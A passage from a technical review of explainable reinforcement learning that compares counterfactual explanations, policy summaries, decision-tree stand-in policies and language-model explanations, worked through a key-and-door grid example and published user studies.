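At the fork, the bonus for RIGHT has to exceed 4.751. The bonus shrinks as the simulation moves away from the current state, so the agent gradually returns to its normal behaviour. The supervisor would learn that LEFT leads to a key, a hot tile and a door, and RIGHT to a coin. That list has no times or probabilities. The researchers suggest simulating only the most likely course of events. If the tile burned the agent 40% of the time, an explanation produced that way would never mention a burn.

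Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, use video to compare what the agent does with what would have happened had it taken its second-best action. Their method, COViz, forces that action once and then lets the agent follow its policy for a fixed number of steps. In their highway simulator, a red rectangle marks where the car would have been as the two paths diverge.

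### Where to stop the comparison

A video has to end somewhere, and with late rewards the stopping point can reverse the lesson. These are the expected total rewards at the fork in a room with a key, without discounting:

| Moves shown | RIGHT | LEFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 |

Anyone who sees four moves or fewer will conclude the agent made a mistake. A single video also shows only one of the possible outcomes at the hot tile.

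Amitai and colleagues used seven steps, which suited their highway environment. They warn that a shorter video may not show the difference, while a longer one increasingly shows the effects of later decisions. An explainer could instead stop early and add the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. After three moves to the LEFT, this gives −0.81 + 0.729 × 9 = 5.751, which is the correct value, but the supervisor has to take most of that value on trust.

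COViz can also pick which moments to show. It ranks a state by how far apart the two futures end up:

importance = | V(last state after the chosen action) − V(last state after the alternative) |

Here V is the agent's estimate of a state's value. With three-step videos, the fork scores 9, because the agent that went LEFT is two moves from opening the door and the one that went the other way has finished. With five-step videos, it scores 0, because both episodes are over and no reward remains. The measure ignores rewards collected on the way. That does little harm on a highway with no finish line, but it could miss the most important decision in a task whose reward comes at the end.

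Many single actions are also easy to undo. If COViz forced the agent to WAIT once in the passage, the second video would look like the first with a delay of one step. The researchers had this problem when they tried choosing states by the gap between Q-values. The car went straight back to its original path, and the two videos were almost identical. The researchers suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead.

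### Comparing influences along two paths

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also simulate the agent's path and the one the user proposes, but describe the difference in a sentence. One of their examples reads: "If I go up, I fear falling down the stairs; going down feels safer." (The fear is part of a template that the researchers wrote.)

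To fill in the template, they train an "influence predictor" for each source of reward, alongside the agent and on the same experience. For source c, the target is

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

The absolute value makes penalties positive, so the predictor measures how strongly a source affects a state, whether the effect is good or bad. The simpler version of the method averages each predictor along each path and reports the sources whose averages differ.

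This resembles reward decomposition but, as in the HRA method, each predictor makes its estimate as if the agent will pursue that predictor's own source of reward. A path beside the stairs therefore gets a high danger score even if the agent would never step on them. The scores are closer to a measure of exposure than to a prediction of what will happen, and averaging them over the path removes the order of events.

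In return, the agent needs no changes. Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked the predictors by combining them to guess the agent's action. The guesses were right 72% of the time in a grid world and 73% of the time in a more complex game. In the grid world, agreement rose above 90% where the influences were strong. The predictors still don't account for a fair number of decisions.

### When the simulated future goes wrong

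All of this requires a way to find out where the other action would have led. An exact simulator is best, if it can return to an earlier state. Without one, the explainer can use a world model, a network that learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Some agents already have a world model because they use it in training. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) builds on DreamerV3, an agent of this type.

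Each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so errors carry forward. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each step right and never recovered from an error, it would get all of the first five steps right 77% of the time and all of the first thirty right 21% of the time. A single error, such as leaving the key out of the predicted state halfway down the passage, would make the model predict a total of −1 for LEFT instead of 9.

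Counterfactuals are hard for a world model to predict because they involve actions that the agent has learned to avoid. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their models must predict accurately in states the agent rarely visits, and that such models tend to lose details that don't matter to the policy.

Even with a perfect simulator, the result of a forced action can be hard to interpret. Suppose an explainer forces the agent LEFT in a room without a key, where it normally takes the coin. A bad result may be due as much to the agent's poor play in an unfamiliar passage as to the forced action itself. The video would correctly show what this agent would do, but not how good LEFT could be for an agent that knew the passage.

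### Changing the state until the action changes

To answer the developer's question, the explainer instead takes the current state and, usually, an action the user expected, and looks for a similar state in which the agent would take that action.

Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, treat this as a problem of translating images. Existing programs can turn a picture of a horse into one of a zebra and leave the background alone. The researchers sort recorded game screens by the action the agent chose, then train a network to turn a "go left" screen into a "go right" screen. The training has three aims:

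- A second network should be unable to tell the new screen from a real one.
- The second network should classify it as a screen where the agent would take the desired action.
- Translating it back should restore the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

The result can be easy to understand. In one example, Pac-Man doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, and the altered screen shows that it would have if a nearby ghost hadn't been there.

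But the second aim relies on a network's prediction about the agent. When Huber and colleagues gave the altered screens to the agents, they took the desired action in only 46% to 70% of cases, depending on the agent. With an earlier method by Olson and colleagues, the rate was 17% to 28%. A caption stating that the agent would now turn right would therefore often be false. The test was also slightly artificial, because these agents use the last four frames to detect movement, but the researchers had to give them the same altered frame four times.

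This approach has a worse problem for the developer studying the agent's choice at the fork. Every real screen where the agent goes RIGHT has a grey wall and no key. A network that learns to produce realistic screens would probably change both the wall and the key, so the developer still couldn't tell which one affects the agent's choice.

Singh and colleagues train a second world model on the agent's experience in reverse order, so that it predicts the state before an action instead of the one after it. The user names the action they wanted, the forward model predicts its result, and the reverse model produces an image of what the world should have looked like beforehand. The reverse model learns which states came before a given result in training, which doesn't guarantee that the policy would choose the wanted action in the state it produces. The paper doesn't report how often the agent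 would choose that action.

### Requiring a state that the agent can reach

Two states can look alike and still be many moves apart. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore look for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to the altered one. They score each sequence on three properties, where lower is better:

R = the number of actions

F = 1 − the probability that the agent would choose those actions itself

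S = 1 − the probability that the agent then takes the desired action

The total is a weighted sum of the three. R keeps the new state close. F rules out routes that the agent would never take. If the agent always picks up the blue key, explaining what it would do with the red one is misleading. S accounts for chance events that could change the outcome. In one test game, an agent has to line up with a dragon before it shoots, but trees can regrow in the meantime, so a state that would have led to a shot may no longer allow one by the time the agent gets there.

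RACCER searches a tree of possible futures for the best-scoring sequence, keeping only sequences where the agent chooses the desired action. F is calculated from Q-values, which a customer may not have, although Gajcin and Dusparic describe the method as suitable for any agent.

In the dragon game, RACCER found a counterfactual in 75% of cases, and every one was a possible state that led to the desired action. Most of its failures involved actions that a well-trained agent would never take. GANterfactual-RL produced a counterfactual in every case, but 24% of its states broke the rules of the game and only 58% led to the desired action. The comparison is a little unfair to GANterfactual-RL, which was designed for images.

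At the fork, RACCER would find no counterfactual, because no sequence of moves turns a blue wall grey or takes the agent back for the coin. Its counterfactuals show what could still happen, which suits a user who wants to steer the agent from its current state, but the developer wants to know about a room the agent isn't in.

### Searching every small change

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) drops the requirement that the agent can reach the new state. It describes each state as a list of separate features, such as the row, the column and the passenger's location in a taxi game. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in the numerical features, plus one for every other feature that differs. The method searches outwards from the current state, one unit of distance at a time, and checks which action the policy takes in each new state. The nearest states with a different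 action are the minimal counterfactuals. The "robustness region" is the connected set of states around the current one where the action stays the same.

This is what the developer needs. With two features, the search has at most three new rooms to try. Starting from a room with a key and a blue wall, where the agent goes LEFT, it can tell four rules apart:

| The agent goes LEFT if it sees | Key removed | Wall made grey | Minimal counterfactual |
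|---|---|---|---|
| A blue wall | LEFT | RIGHT | Grey wall |
| A key | RIGHT | LEFT | No key |
| Both | RIGHT | RIGHT | Either change |
| At least one of them | LEFT | LEFT | Both changes together |

The answers are exact because they come from the policy itself. The size of the robustness region is harder to interpret, because a small region can mean either that the agent has learned precisely where an action works or that it is still confused. For a taxi about to pick up a passenger, the region shrank from nine states to three during training, as the agent learned that picking up works only in the right place. For a taxi driving towards a passenger, it grew from one state halfway through training to 125 at the end.

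The number of states an exact search must check grows quickly with distance. A state with 30 yes-or-no features has 30 neighbours at a distance of one, 435 at two and 4,060 at three. The method also needs meaningful features, so it would be of little use on raw pixels. It accepts a switch to any other action, whereas the other methods let the user name one. This makes no difference at the fork, where there are only two actions.

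| Method | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Many recorded screens with the agent's actions, and a new generator for each agent | The agent often doesn't take the desired action |
| Reverse world model | An agent that learns with a world model, and a second model of the same size | Predictions depend on what the agent met in training |
| RACCER | A simulator, Q-values and a search for each explanation | Sometimes finds nothing |
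| STACHE | A list of distinct features and the ability to run the policy on any state | The search can grow very quickly, and may include impossible states |

### Impossible states and multiple answers

STACHE doesn't distinguish between unfamiliar states and impossible ones. In the taxi game, the taxi can reach 404 of the 500 combinations of features. If the nearest counterfactual is among the other 96, it correctly describes the network but shows a mistake that the agent will never make. A blue-walled room without a key is unfamiliar but possible, so a rule that allowed only states like those in the recordings would exclude the developer's most useful test.

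Another problem is that several counterfactuals can be true at once. Suppose that the agent goes LEFT only if it sees both a key and a blue wall. "It would have gone RIGHT without the key" is correct, but a developer who sees only that explanation may conclude that the agent has learned to respond to the key, as intended. In a room with a key and grey walls, the agent will walk past the door. STACHE would prevent this mistake because it returns every change that ties for the smallest. RACCER returns only the best-scoring counterfactual, and Gajcin and Dusparic leave generating a more varied set to future work.

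The definition of the smallest change is also a choice. In the taxi game, moving the taxi one square and moving the passenger to another corner of the map both count as one change. Doubling the weight of one feature could produce a different explanation of the same decision. COViz involves a similar choice because it uses the second-best action as the alternative, which may not be the one the user had in mind. Letting users name the alternative, as the methods of van der Waa et al. and Alabdulkarim et al. do, would be safer.

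### Whether people learned from the comparisons

| Method | Task | Comparison group | People analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COViz, first study | Say which of two rewards a car prioritises | Clips with no added explanation | 115 of 147 | 42% correct, against 31% |
| COViz, second study | The same | Reward bars, seen by the same people | 49 of 50 | 40%, against 48% |
| Experiential Explanations, grid world | Predict the agent's route in two episodes | No explanation | 81, in four groups | Both right: 86%, against 55% |
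| Experiential Explanations, complex game | Predict what the agent will do next | Value estimates, or no explanation | 96 | Rose from 40% to 71%; no change in the other groups |
| Reverse world model | Identify what made the agent fail | The same video and snapshots without the generated images | 70 | 64.86%, against 26.52% |
| GANterfactual-RL | Pick the object that matters most to each of three Pac-Man agents | The original screens alone | 81 of 90, in three groups | 1.65 out of 3, against 0.8 |
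| RACCER | Predict the agent's action in new states | GANterfactual-RL | 121 of 153 | 76.19%, against 70.94% |

The evidence for COViz on its own is weak. Amitai and colleagues call it beneficial, but don't report a test of the difference between 42% and 31%. It did help when they combined it with reward bars, which raised the scores to 64% and 63%. But in the second study, 57% of participants ranked COViz alone first and 53% ranked the combination last. Neither study involved a long wait for a reward, because the car earns rewards for how it drives from moment to moment.

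The reverse world model produced the largest gain over a control group, in a task that suited it very well. Singh and colleagues trained each agent to make coffee in one unchanging kitchen, then moved, blocked or removed an object. The generated images showed roughly what the agent had expected to see, so people could look for differences between the images and the actual kitchen. When the missing object wasn't essential to the recipe, only 27% identified the cause, compared with 3% of the control group. People who saw the images also reported more trust and less mental effort. Nobody tested whether they could use what they learned to get the agent working again.

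In the grid-world study of Experiential Explanations, the improvement over no explanation was statistically significant, but the improvements over a heat map of the agent's values (63%) and a comparison of Q-values (67%) were not. In the second study, participants were asked what the agent would do next, and the explanation listed what it would prioritise next, so the explanation already gave them much of the answer.

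GANterfactual-RL roughly doubled people's scores, but they were no more satisfied than those who saw only the original screens, and some complained about visual flaws in the images. They were also no better at choosing which agent should play for them, perhaps because that also requires knowledge of the game. The agent that avoided ghosts survived about nine times as long as the one that hunted them, but scored less than half as many points.

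People made about one more correct prediction in twenty with RACCER than with GANterfactual-RL. The study had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether either method was better than no explanation. People correctly chose which of two agents would better suit a given goal 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with GANterfactual-RL. The difference isn't significant, and both rates are close to guessing. They rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, more detailed and more complete, but not significantly more actionable, even though RACCER uses reachable states in order to give practical advice.

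## Describing the whole policy with selected clips or a simpler policy

A counterfactual explains one decision, but someone deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how it behaves in many situations. Watching it for hours would show them mostly routine behavior. Researchers have developed two shortcuts. A policy summary is a small set of clips or states that shows how the agent generally behaves. A stand-in policy is a readable model, such as a decision tree, that imitates the agent's original policy.

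### Picking the moments that matter most

HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir published in 2018, looks for states where a wrong action would cost the agent a lot. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the importance of a state as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A state's importance is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values in that state. While the agent plays, the algorithm keeps a list of a fixed number of states. When it meets a state with a larger gap than the least important one on the list, it replaces that one with the new state. It also saves the steps just before and after each state to make a short clip.

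In a room with a key, the gaps are:

| Where the agent is | Best action | Worst action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fork | LEFT, 5.751 | RIGHT, 1 | 4.751 |
| Before the key | FORWARD, 6.39 | WAIT, 5.751 | 0.639 |
| Before the hot tile | FORWARD, 7.1 | WAIT, 6.39 | 0.71 |
| Before the empty step | FORWARD, 9 | WAIT, 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Before the door | FORWARD, 10 | WAIT, 9 | 1.0 |

The fork has by far the largest gap, even though the +10 arrives four moves later, because Q-values include later rewards. But if the clip stops before the door, the viewer will only see the agent ignore a coin and perhaps get burned.

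If the agent plays a hundred rooms, the fork will have the largest gap in every room with a key, so a summary of three clips would show the same choice three times. A later version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one on the list and replaces it only if the new state has a larger gap. It could therefore keep one clip of the fork with a key, one of the fork without a key (a gap of 1.81) and one of the door.

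The choice of formula also matters. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) uses a variant by Huber and colleagues that subtracts the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest. The two formulas give the same result when there are only two actions. But suppose the agent could also jump into a pit at any point, which gives a reward of −20 and ends the episode. The original formula would then give a gap of 25.751 at the fork and 30 before the door, so the fork would drop from first place to last. With the variant, the gaps would stay as they are in the table.

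Both formulas rely on the agent's own estimates. If the agent hasn't learned that an action is dangerous, the gap may be small, and the summary may leave out the agent's worst mistakes.

Amitai and Amir cite the original HIGHLIGHTS study and a 2020 study by Huber and colleagues as evidence that the method helps people judge what an agent can do. Huber and colleagues also tried adding saliency maps to the clips. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, describe a related 2018 study in which seeing an agent's actions in "critical states" helped people pick the better of two policies. They point out that the study didn't test whether people could predict what the agent would do.

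### What viewers infer from the clips

Another approach is to choose the clips that would best help a viewer work out the rest of the policy. This requires an assumption about how viewers reason. They might infer the agent's rewards and use them to predict its actions, or they might expect it to act as it did in the most similar clip.

Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, tested both assumptions about how viewers reason. A summary designed for one way of reasoning worked less well for a simulated viewer who used the other. In a study with people, participants' way of reasoning depended on the context, and matching the summary to it could improve their predictions.

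At the fork, the two ways of reasoning can lead to different predictions. Someone who saw the agent pass up a coin to reach the door may conclude that its goal is the door, and expect it to go LEFT in a grey-walled room with a key. Someone who looks for the most similar clip may notice the grey wall and expect RIGHT. If the agent follows the wall colour, the second person is right, but neither person could tell from the clips that it does.

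### Showing where two policies disagree

Separate summaries are a poor way to compare two agents. As Amitai and Amir point out, two good agents may have the same most important states and make the same choices in them, so their summaries look alike even if they behave differently elsewhere. Their algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for the differences directly:

1. Let the first agent play, and check at every step what the second would do.
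2. When they choose different actions, let the second agent continue on its own for a few steps and record where it goes.
3. Return to the point of disagreement and carry on with the first agent.
4. Repeat the process with the roles reversed, because the agent in control determines which situations come up.
5. Rank the disagreements by the difference in value between the states that the two agents end up in, and show the most important ones with both agents on screen.

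The algorithm rescales each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, since agents with different rewards may use different scales. It then values a state by adding both agents' estimates. Amitai and Amir compare where the agents end up because a disagreement can be strong but unimportant. For example, one car may overtake on the left and another on the right, each with a low estimate for the other's choice, and both may soon be back in the same position.

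In user studies, people picked the better agent significantly more often with disagreement clips than with HIGHLIGHTS. The clips were no worse than HIGHLIGHTS at conveying how the agents' behaviour differed, but they had no clear advantage there. When rewards come late, the ranking has the same weakness as COViz, because it compares final states and ignores any rewards the agents collected on the way.

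The algorithm also can only find disagreements that come up during play. An agent that follows the key and one that follows the wall colour would never disagree in the training rooms. To see them disagree, the developer would first have to put a key in a grey-walled room.

### Judging whether an update helped

People face a similar comparison when an agent changes in response to their feedback. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people can tell if the new policy is better. The agent moved around a grid, where it could collect coloured balls worth 4, 2 or −2 points. It lost 3 points for entering lava and 0.1 for every step.

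The 280 participants in the analysis went through five rounds. In each, they watched the agent and corrected actions they disagreed with. The system then picked whichever of several ready-made policies best matched their corrections so far. Three groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. The first saw them on the board where they had just given feedback, the second on a random board, and the third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and got the new policy automatically.

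The third group was the most accurate at choosing the policy with the better average score across 18 boards. The results for the first and third groups depended on what counted as a correct choice:

| | Same board as the feedback | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful updates, scored on the feedback board | 89.8% correct | 77.7% correct |
| Harmful updates, scored across all 18 boards | 42.0% correct | 72.7% correct |

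People who saw only the familiar board did worse than chance at spotting updates that were harmful overall. An update can fix the mistakes someone has just corrected but cause new ones elsewhere. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the explanations, and the group that saw the familiar board rated them higher on how well they showed the effect of its feedback.

To choose the third group's board, the system calculated both policies' scores on each board, using the scoring rules it had shown participants. A system that can do this could simply report which policy has the better average. The comparison would be more useful when the system doesn't know exactly what the user wants, but then it would need another way to choose the board. A single extreme board could also mislead people if an update makes the agent worse on that board but better on almost all others.

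### Letting users search for clips

In the methods described so far, the designer decides which moments are worth showing. *ASQ-IT* lets users specify through drop-down menus how a clip starts, how it ends and what happens in between. In one example, a user asks for clips in which a car moves from lane 1 to lane 4, then narrows the search to clips where it stays behind another car throughout.

The system translates each query into a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. It builds an automaton from the formula, a simple machine that reads a clip one step at a time and tracks which parts of the query the clip has satisfied. The system runs the automaton on a library of recordings and plays the clips that match, without needing the agent's Q-values or network.

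An expert chooses the terms in the menus, which limits what users can ask. Even so, the highway version allows 30,000 queries, and the version for Frogger, a game about crossing a road and a river, allows almost 11 billion. The developers noticed that their frog sometimes moved backwards for no obvious reason. A user could investigate this by asking for clips where the frog moves backwards even though the road ahead is clear.

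In the debugging study, participants did better with ASQ-IT than with a fixed summary. The researchers also saw them form hypotheses about the agent, test them and reject some. ASQ-IT therefore seems to suit a developer who already suspects something. At the fork, however, a search for "key and grey wall" would return nothing, because no recording shows that combination, and the developer still wouldn't know what the agent would do there.

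### Training a stand-in policy

Viewers of clips have to work out the agent's rule themselves, whereas a stand-in policy gives them an explicit rule to read. The simplest way to make a stand-in is to run the original policy, record each state and the action taken, and fit a readable model that predicts the action from the state.

The weakness of this approach is that the recordings include only states the original policy visits. Suppose a stand-in wrongly goes LEFT in a room without a key. The original never does this, so the recordings don't show what to do next. In the recordings, every move through the passage is FORWARD, so the stand-in will probably walk straight onto the hot tile. One mistake takes it into unfamiliar states, where it is more likely to make others.

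A standard solution, called dataset aggregation, is to let the stand-in act and record what the original policy would do in every state the stand-in reaches. The developer adds these choices to the training data, refits the stand-in and repeats the process. This requires access to the original policy, whose choices may be poor in states it has rarely visited.

VIPER, a 2018 method by Bastani and colleagues, combines this with weights. Each state's weight is the original policy's value there minus the lowest Q-value. If the original always takes its best action, this is the same gap that HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. In a room with a key, the gaps at the five states add up to 8, so the fork gets 4.751/8, or 59%, of the weight. Without weights, it would get 20%. If a small tree can't match the original everywhere, the weights prioritize matching it at the fork.

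### Why high agreement can hide a costly mistake

Researchers often measure a stand-in's fidelity by how frequently it chooses the same action as the original policy. This measure can be very misleading when rewards come late. For example, suppose three stand-ins each make one mistake in a room with a key. The original policy's expected return is 9, without discounting.

| The stand-in's only mistake | Agreement on the original's states | Agreement weighted by the gaps | Expected return |
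|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the coin at the fork | 80% | 40.6% | 1 |
| Waits forever before the key | 80% | 92.0% | 0 |
| Waits forever before the door | 80% | 87.5% | −1 |

The first stand-in matches the original in four of the five states, but it never reaches those four because it always takes the coin. If the passage were longer and the original made a hundred choices on its way to the door, a stand-in that was wrong only at the fork would score 99% and still earn a reward of 1.

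Weighting by the gaps exposes this mistake, since the stand-in matches only 3.249 of the total weight of 8. But it makes the other two stand-ins look better than they are. The gap before the key is only 0.639 because the Q-value for WAIT is the expected return if the agent waits once and then follows the original policy. The stand-in waits every time it is in that state, so it never leaves.

Measuring agreement on the states that the stand-in reaches would reveal all three faults. The first stand-in makes one choice, which is wrong, so it scores 0%. The others score lower the longer they wait. Dataset aggregation helps for the same reason, because the states where the stand-in gets stuck would appear repeatedly in the training data with FORWARD as the right answer.

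If an agent's rewards come late, the fidelity score of a simpler policy that imitates it should come with the simpler policy's return and how often the two agree in the states the simpler policy reaches. A low return shows that the simpler policy differs from the agent in some way that matters, but a high return doesn't show that the two behave alike.

### Fidelity and return in recent stand-ins

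SILVER, a 2025 method by Li, Siddique and Cao, approximates an agent's policy with a simple equation fitted to states near the boundaries between actions. To find these states, it calculates Shapley values for the features of each state, groups states with similar values into one cluster per action, and looks for states about halfway between pairs of clusters. The method was limited to tasks with two actions and a few clearly defined features.

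In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) extend SILVER to Atari games. They run the original policy on each boundary state to see which action it takes, because distances between clusters are unreliable when there are many actions. They then fit decision trees and two kinds of equation. One boundary state for each pair of actions gives only 36 states for Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and 153 for Road Runner, which has 18.

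A simpler policy's agreement with the original was not a reliable guide to its return. In Ms. Pac-Man, one simpler policy chose the same action as the original 82.9% of the time but scored poorly. A tree for Road Runner agreed only 54.7% of the time and scored slightly better than the original.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary states and trains on every state that the original visits in 1,000 episodes. The table shows each stand-in's return as a percentage of the original's. PPO, DQN and A2C are standard algorithms for training the original agent.

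| Game | Original trained with | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | About 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| | DQN | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | About 0% |
| | DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| | A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| | DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

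The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games. They took the same action at every step, so any stand-in could match them perfectly.

Logistic regression gives each action its own score and converts the scores into probabilities. Linear regression calculates a single number and rounds it to the nearest action, so a result of 6.76 means action 7. Rounding makes little sense when the action numbers are only labels, and in LunarLander the errors built up until the spacecraft crashed.

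The last row shows why neither measure is enough alone. The tree agreed with the original policy in 78.0% of states but earned less than half its return, while logistic regression agreed in 73.0% and earned almost twice the original's return. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is reasonable for someone who wants to replace the original policy, but not for someone who wants to understand it, because a stand-in that earns almost twice as much describes a different, better policy.

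### Whether people can read the result

A tree can be accurate and still be too large to read. *ReShap* prints its trees only to a depth of three, but the returns it reports come from the full trees. A reader therefore sees a simplified version of a tree that itself only approximates the original policy.

To follow a tree, readers also need to know what its features mean. For the Atari games, a neural network first reduces the screen to 16 numbers. The first test in the Ms. Pac-Man tree is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but nobody knows what feature 13 represents. The LunarLander trees are much easier to follow because they test physical quantities. In one example, the spacecraft is descending and isn't rotating much, so the tree fires the main engine.

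Both papers include a study in which people work out a tree's choice in four Ms. Pac-Man states and rate their trust in it. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues recruited 50 participants. The task follows a protocol by Kohler and colleagues (2025). It tests whether people can follow the tree, not whether the tree describes the original agent.

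Another problem with the *ReShap* study is that its questions apparently don't fit the tree in *ReShap*. They give values in the thousands for features 2, 4 and 12, which fit the tree in Qian and Zhao's earlier paper, where those features have thresholds of that size. We therefore can't learn much about the newer method from the answers.

### Trees, text and programs

Tambwekar and Gombolay tested how the format of a readable policy affects people's understanding of it. They presented a decision tree of depth three for driving a car on a three-lane highway as a tree, a paragraph of text, simplified and indented text, and a program made of if-else statements. All four versions contained the same rules, so any difference between the groups should come from the format.

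Each of the 231 participants watched a one-minute video of the car, then predicted its next moves in four short clips and said how confident they were. They then repeated the four predictions with one of the explanations in front of them. The researchers scored each person's improvement as

score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

Here δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who went from four confident wrong answers to four confident right ones would score 8.

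After adjusting for other factors, the tree group got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than the group with simplified text, and about 1.1 more than the group with ordinary text. Trees also raised the improvement score by 2.5 points compared with simplified text, and programs raised it by 1.4. But people rated the simplified text more useful than either the tree or the program. The format had no significant effect on trust.

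Text became less helpful compared with trees and programs as people's experience of computer science increased. Only 46 participants reported any such experience, so the pattern among experts is uncertain. The study also varied the opening video, which showed the car either reaching a finish line or crashing. Seeing a crash worsened people's attitude to the system but didn't affect how well they used the explanation.

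These results support giving people a tree when they need to predict an agent's next moves, even if they would rather read a paragraph. But the results apply to a small tree. The policy came from a collection of 200 that people had specified for the car, and the largest tree in that collection had a depth of three. A full tree for an Atari game might be harder to use than a short description of the same policy.

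### Putting the readable policy in charge

Tambwekar and Gombolay object that a stand-in may not represent the agent's actual policy. They favour differentiable decision trees, which learn the task directly. During training, each test in the tree gives a graded answer between yes and no, so that the learning algorithm can adjust it gradually. Afterwards, the developer can turn the graded tests into ordinary yes-or-no ones. This can change some of the tree's choices, so the yes-or-no tree describes the agent's policy exactly only if the agent also uses that tree to act.

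If a decision tree standing in for a neural network earns 99% of the network's return, the developer could replace the network with the tree. The tree would then be the policy, so its low agreement with the network would no longer make the explanation wrong. The developer would still need to test the tree in unfamiliar situations, such as a grey-walled room with a key, because a good average return in the training rooms doesn't show how it would act there.

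This option makes most sense in tasks like LunarLander, where the inputs already have a clear meaning. In the Atari games, the tree would still depend on a neural network to turn the screen into 16 numbers. People could read how the agent uses those numbers to choose an action, but not what the numbers represent.

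## Explaining an agent in ordinary language

An explanation such as "It went left because it saw a key" is much easier to follow than a decision tree that tests feature 13, but it may be wrong, and readers can't tell from the wording. How much to trust it depends on how it was produced. A program trained on people's commentary writes what a person might have said about the move. A language model that describes another agent uses the data it receives about that agent and its own general knowledge. Some agents write out their reasoning before they act, so the same system produces the text and picks the action.

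### Commentary learned from human players

In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) treated explanation as translation from the states and actions of the game Frogger into English. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played and collected 225 pairs of actions and comments. From these they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that produces similar sentences for any situation, and trained a translation network on its output. On three maps, the network's sentence matched the right rule 69% to 80% of the time, compared with 17% to 20% for always using the most common rule. People were also more satisfied with its sentences than with a robot that only announced its moves or one that only displayed numbers.

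Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, trained a network directly on what players said. The game, a version of Frogger, paused for ten seconds after each move so that the player could explain it aloud. One version of the network received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, while another received the whole board. For the same move to the right, the 7 × 7 version produced a sentence saying that there were cars to the left and in front, and the whole-board version produced one saying that a more central position left more time to react to cars from either side. People preferred the more detailed sentences for forming a stable picture of the agent's behaviour.

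The researchers wanted explanations like those a person would give if they had made the move. They did not claim in either paper that the sentences revealed how the agent chose its moves, and pointed out that people also give plausible reasons without knowing exactly how they decided. They expected such sentences to be quick to produce and easy for non-experts to understand, and suggested adding other tools for anyone who needed a more accurate account. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), which looks back on the project, calls its first stage an "existence proof" that a program could generate satisfactory rationales.

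The 2019 network couldn't have revealed the agent's reasons, because its input was only the board and the frog's position, last move and remaining lives. It received nothing from inside the agent, such as Q-values, so it couldn't distinguish two agents that made the same move on the same board for different reasons. At the fork, a network like this would produce "I went left to get the key" both for an agent that follows the key and for one that follows the wall colour.

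### Giving a language model data about the agent

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, gave language models more to work with. Each prompt contained the state, the agent's action, the effects of that action and a score for each input feature. The scores came from Integrated Gradients, which calculates them from the network's gradients. The researchers compared three ways of producing an explanation:

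- **Prompting:** the model reasons step by step and writes one explanation.
- **Tree search:** the model criticises its explanation, rewrites it and scores the versions. After four rounds, the version with the best score wins.
- **Fine-tuning:** the model first trains on 500 explanations per task, which the language model o1-preview wrote and the researchers checked.

Human experts scored the results from 0 to 2 for soundness, meaning that an explanation gets the physics right and connects the action to the agent's goal. These are the average scores for 15 states in LunarLander:

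| Language model | Prompting | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The small Llama models gained more from fine-tuning than from tree search, apparently because they evaluated their own drafts poorly. When DeepSeek R1 criticised and scored the smallest model's drafts, that model's tree-search result rose from 1.00 to 2.00. The two models built for step-by-step reasoning, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, had almost no room to improve, so newer models may not need either technique for a task this simple.

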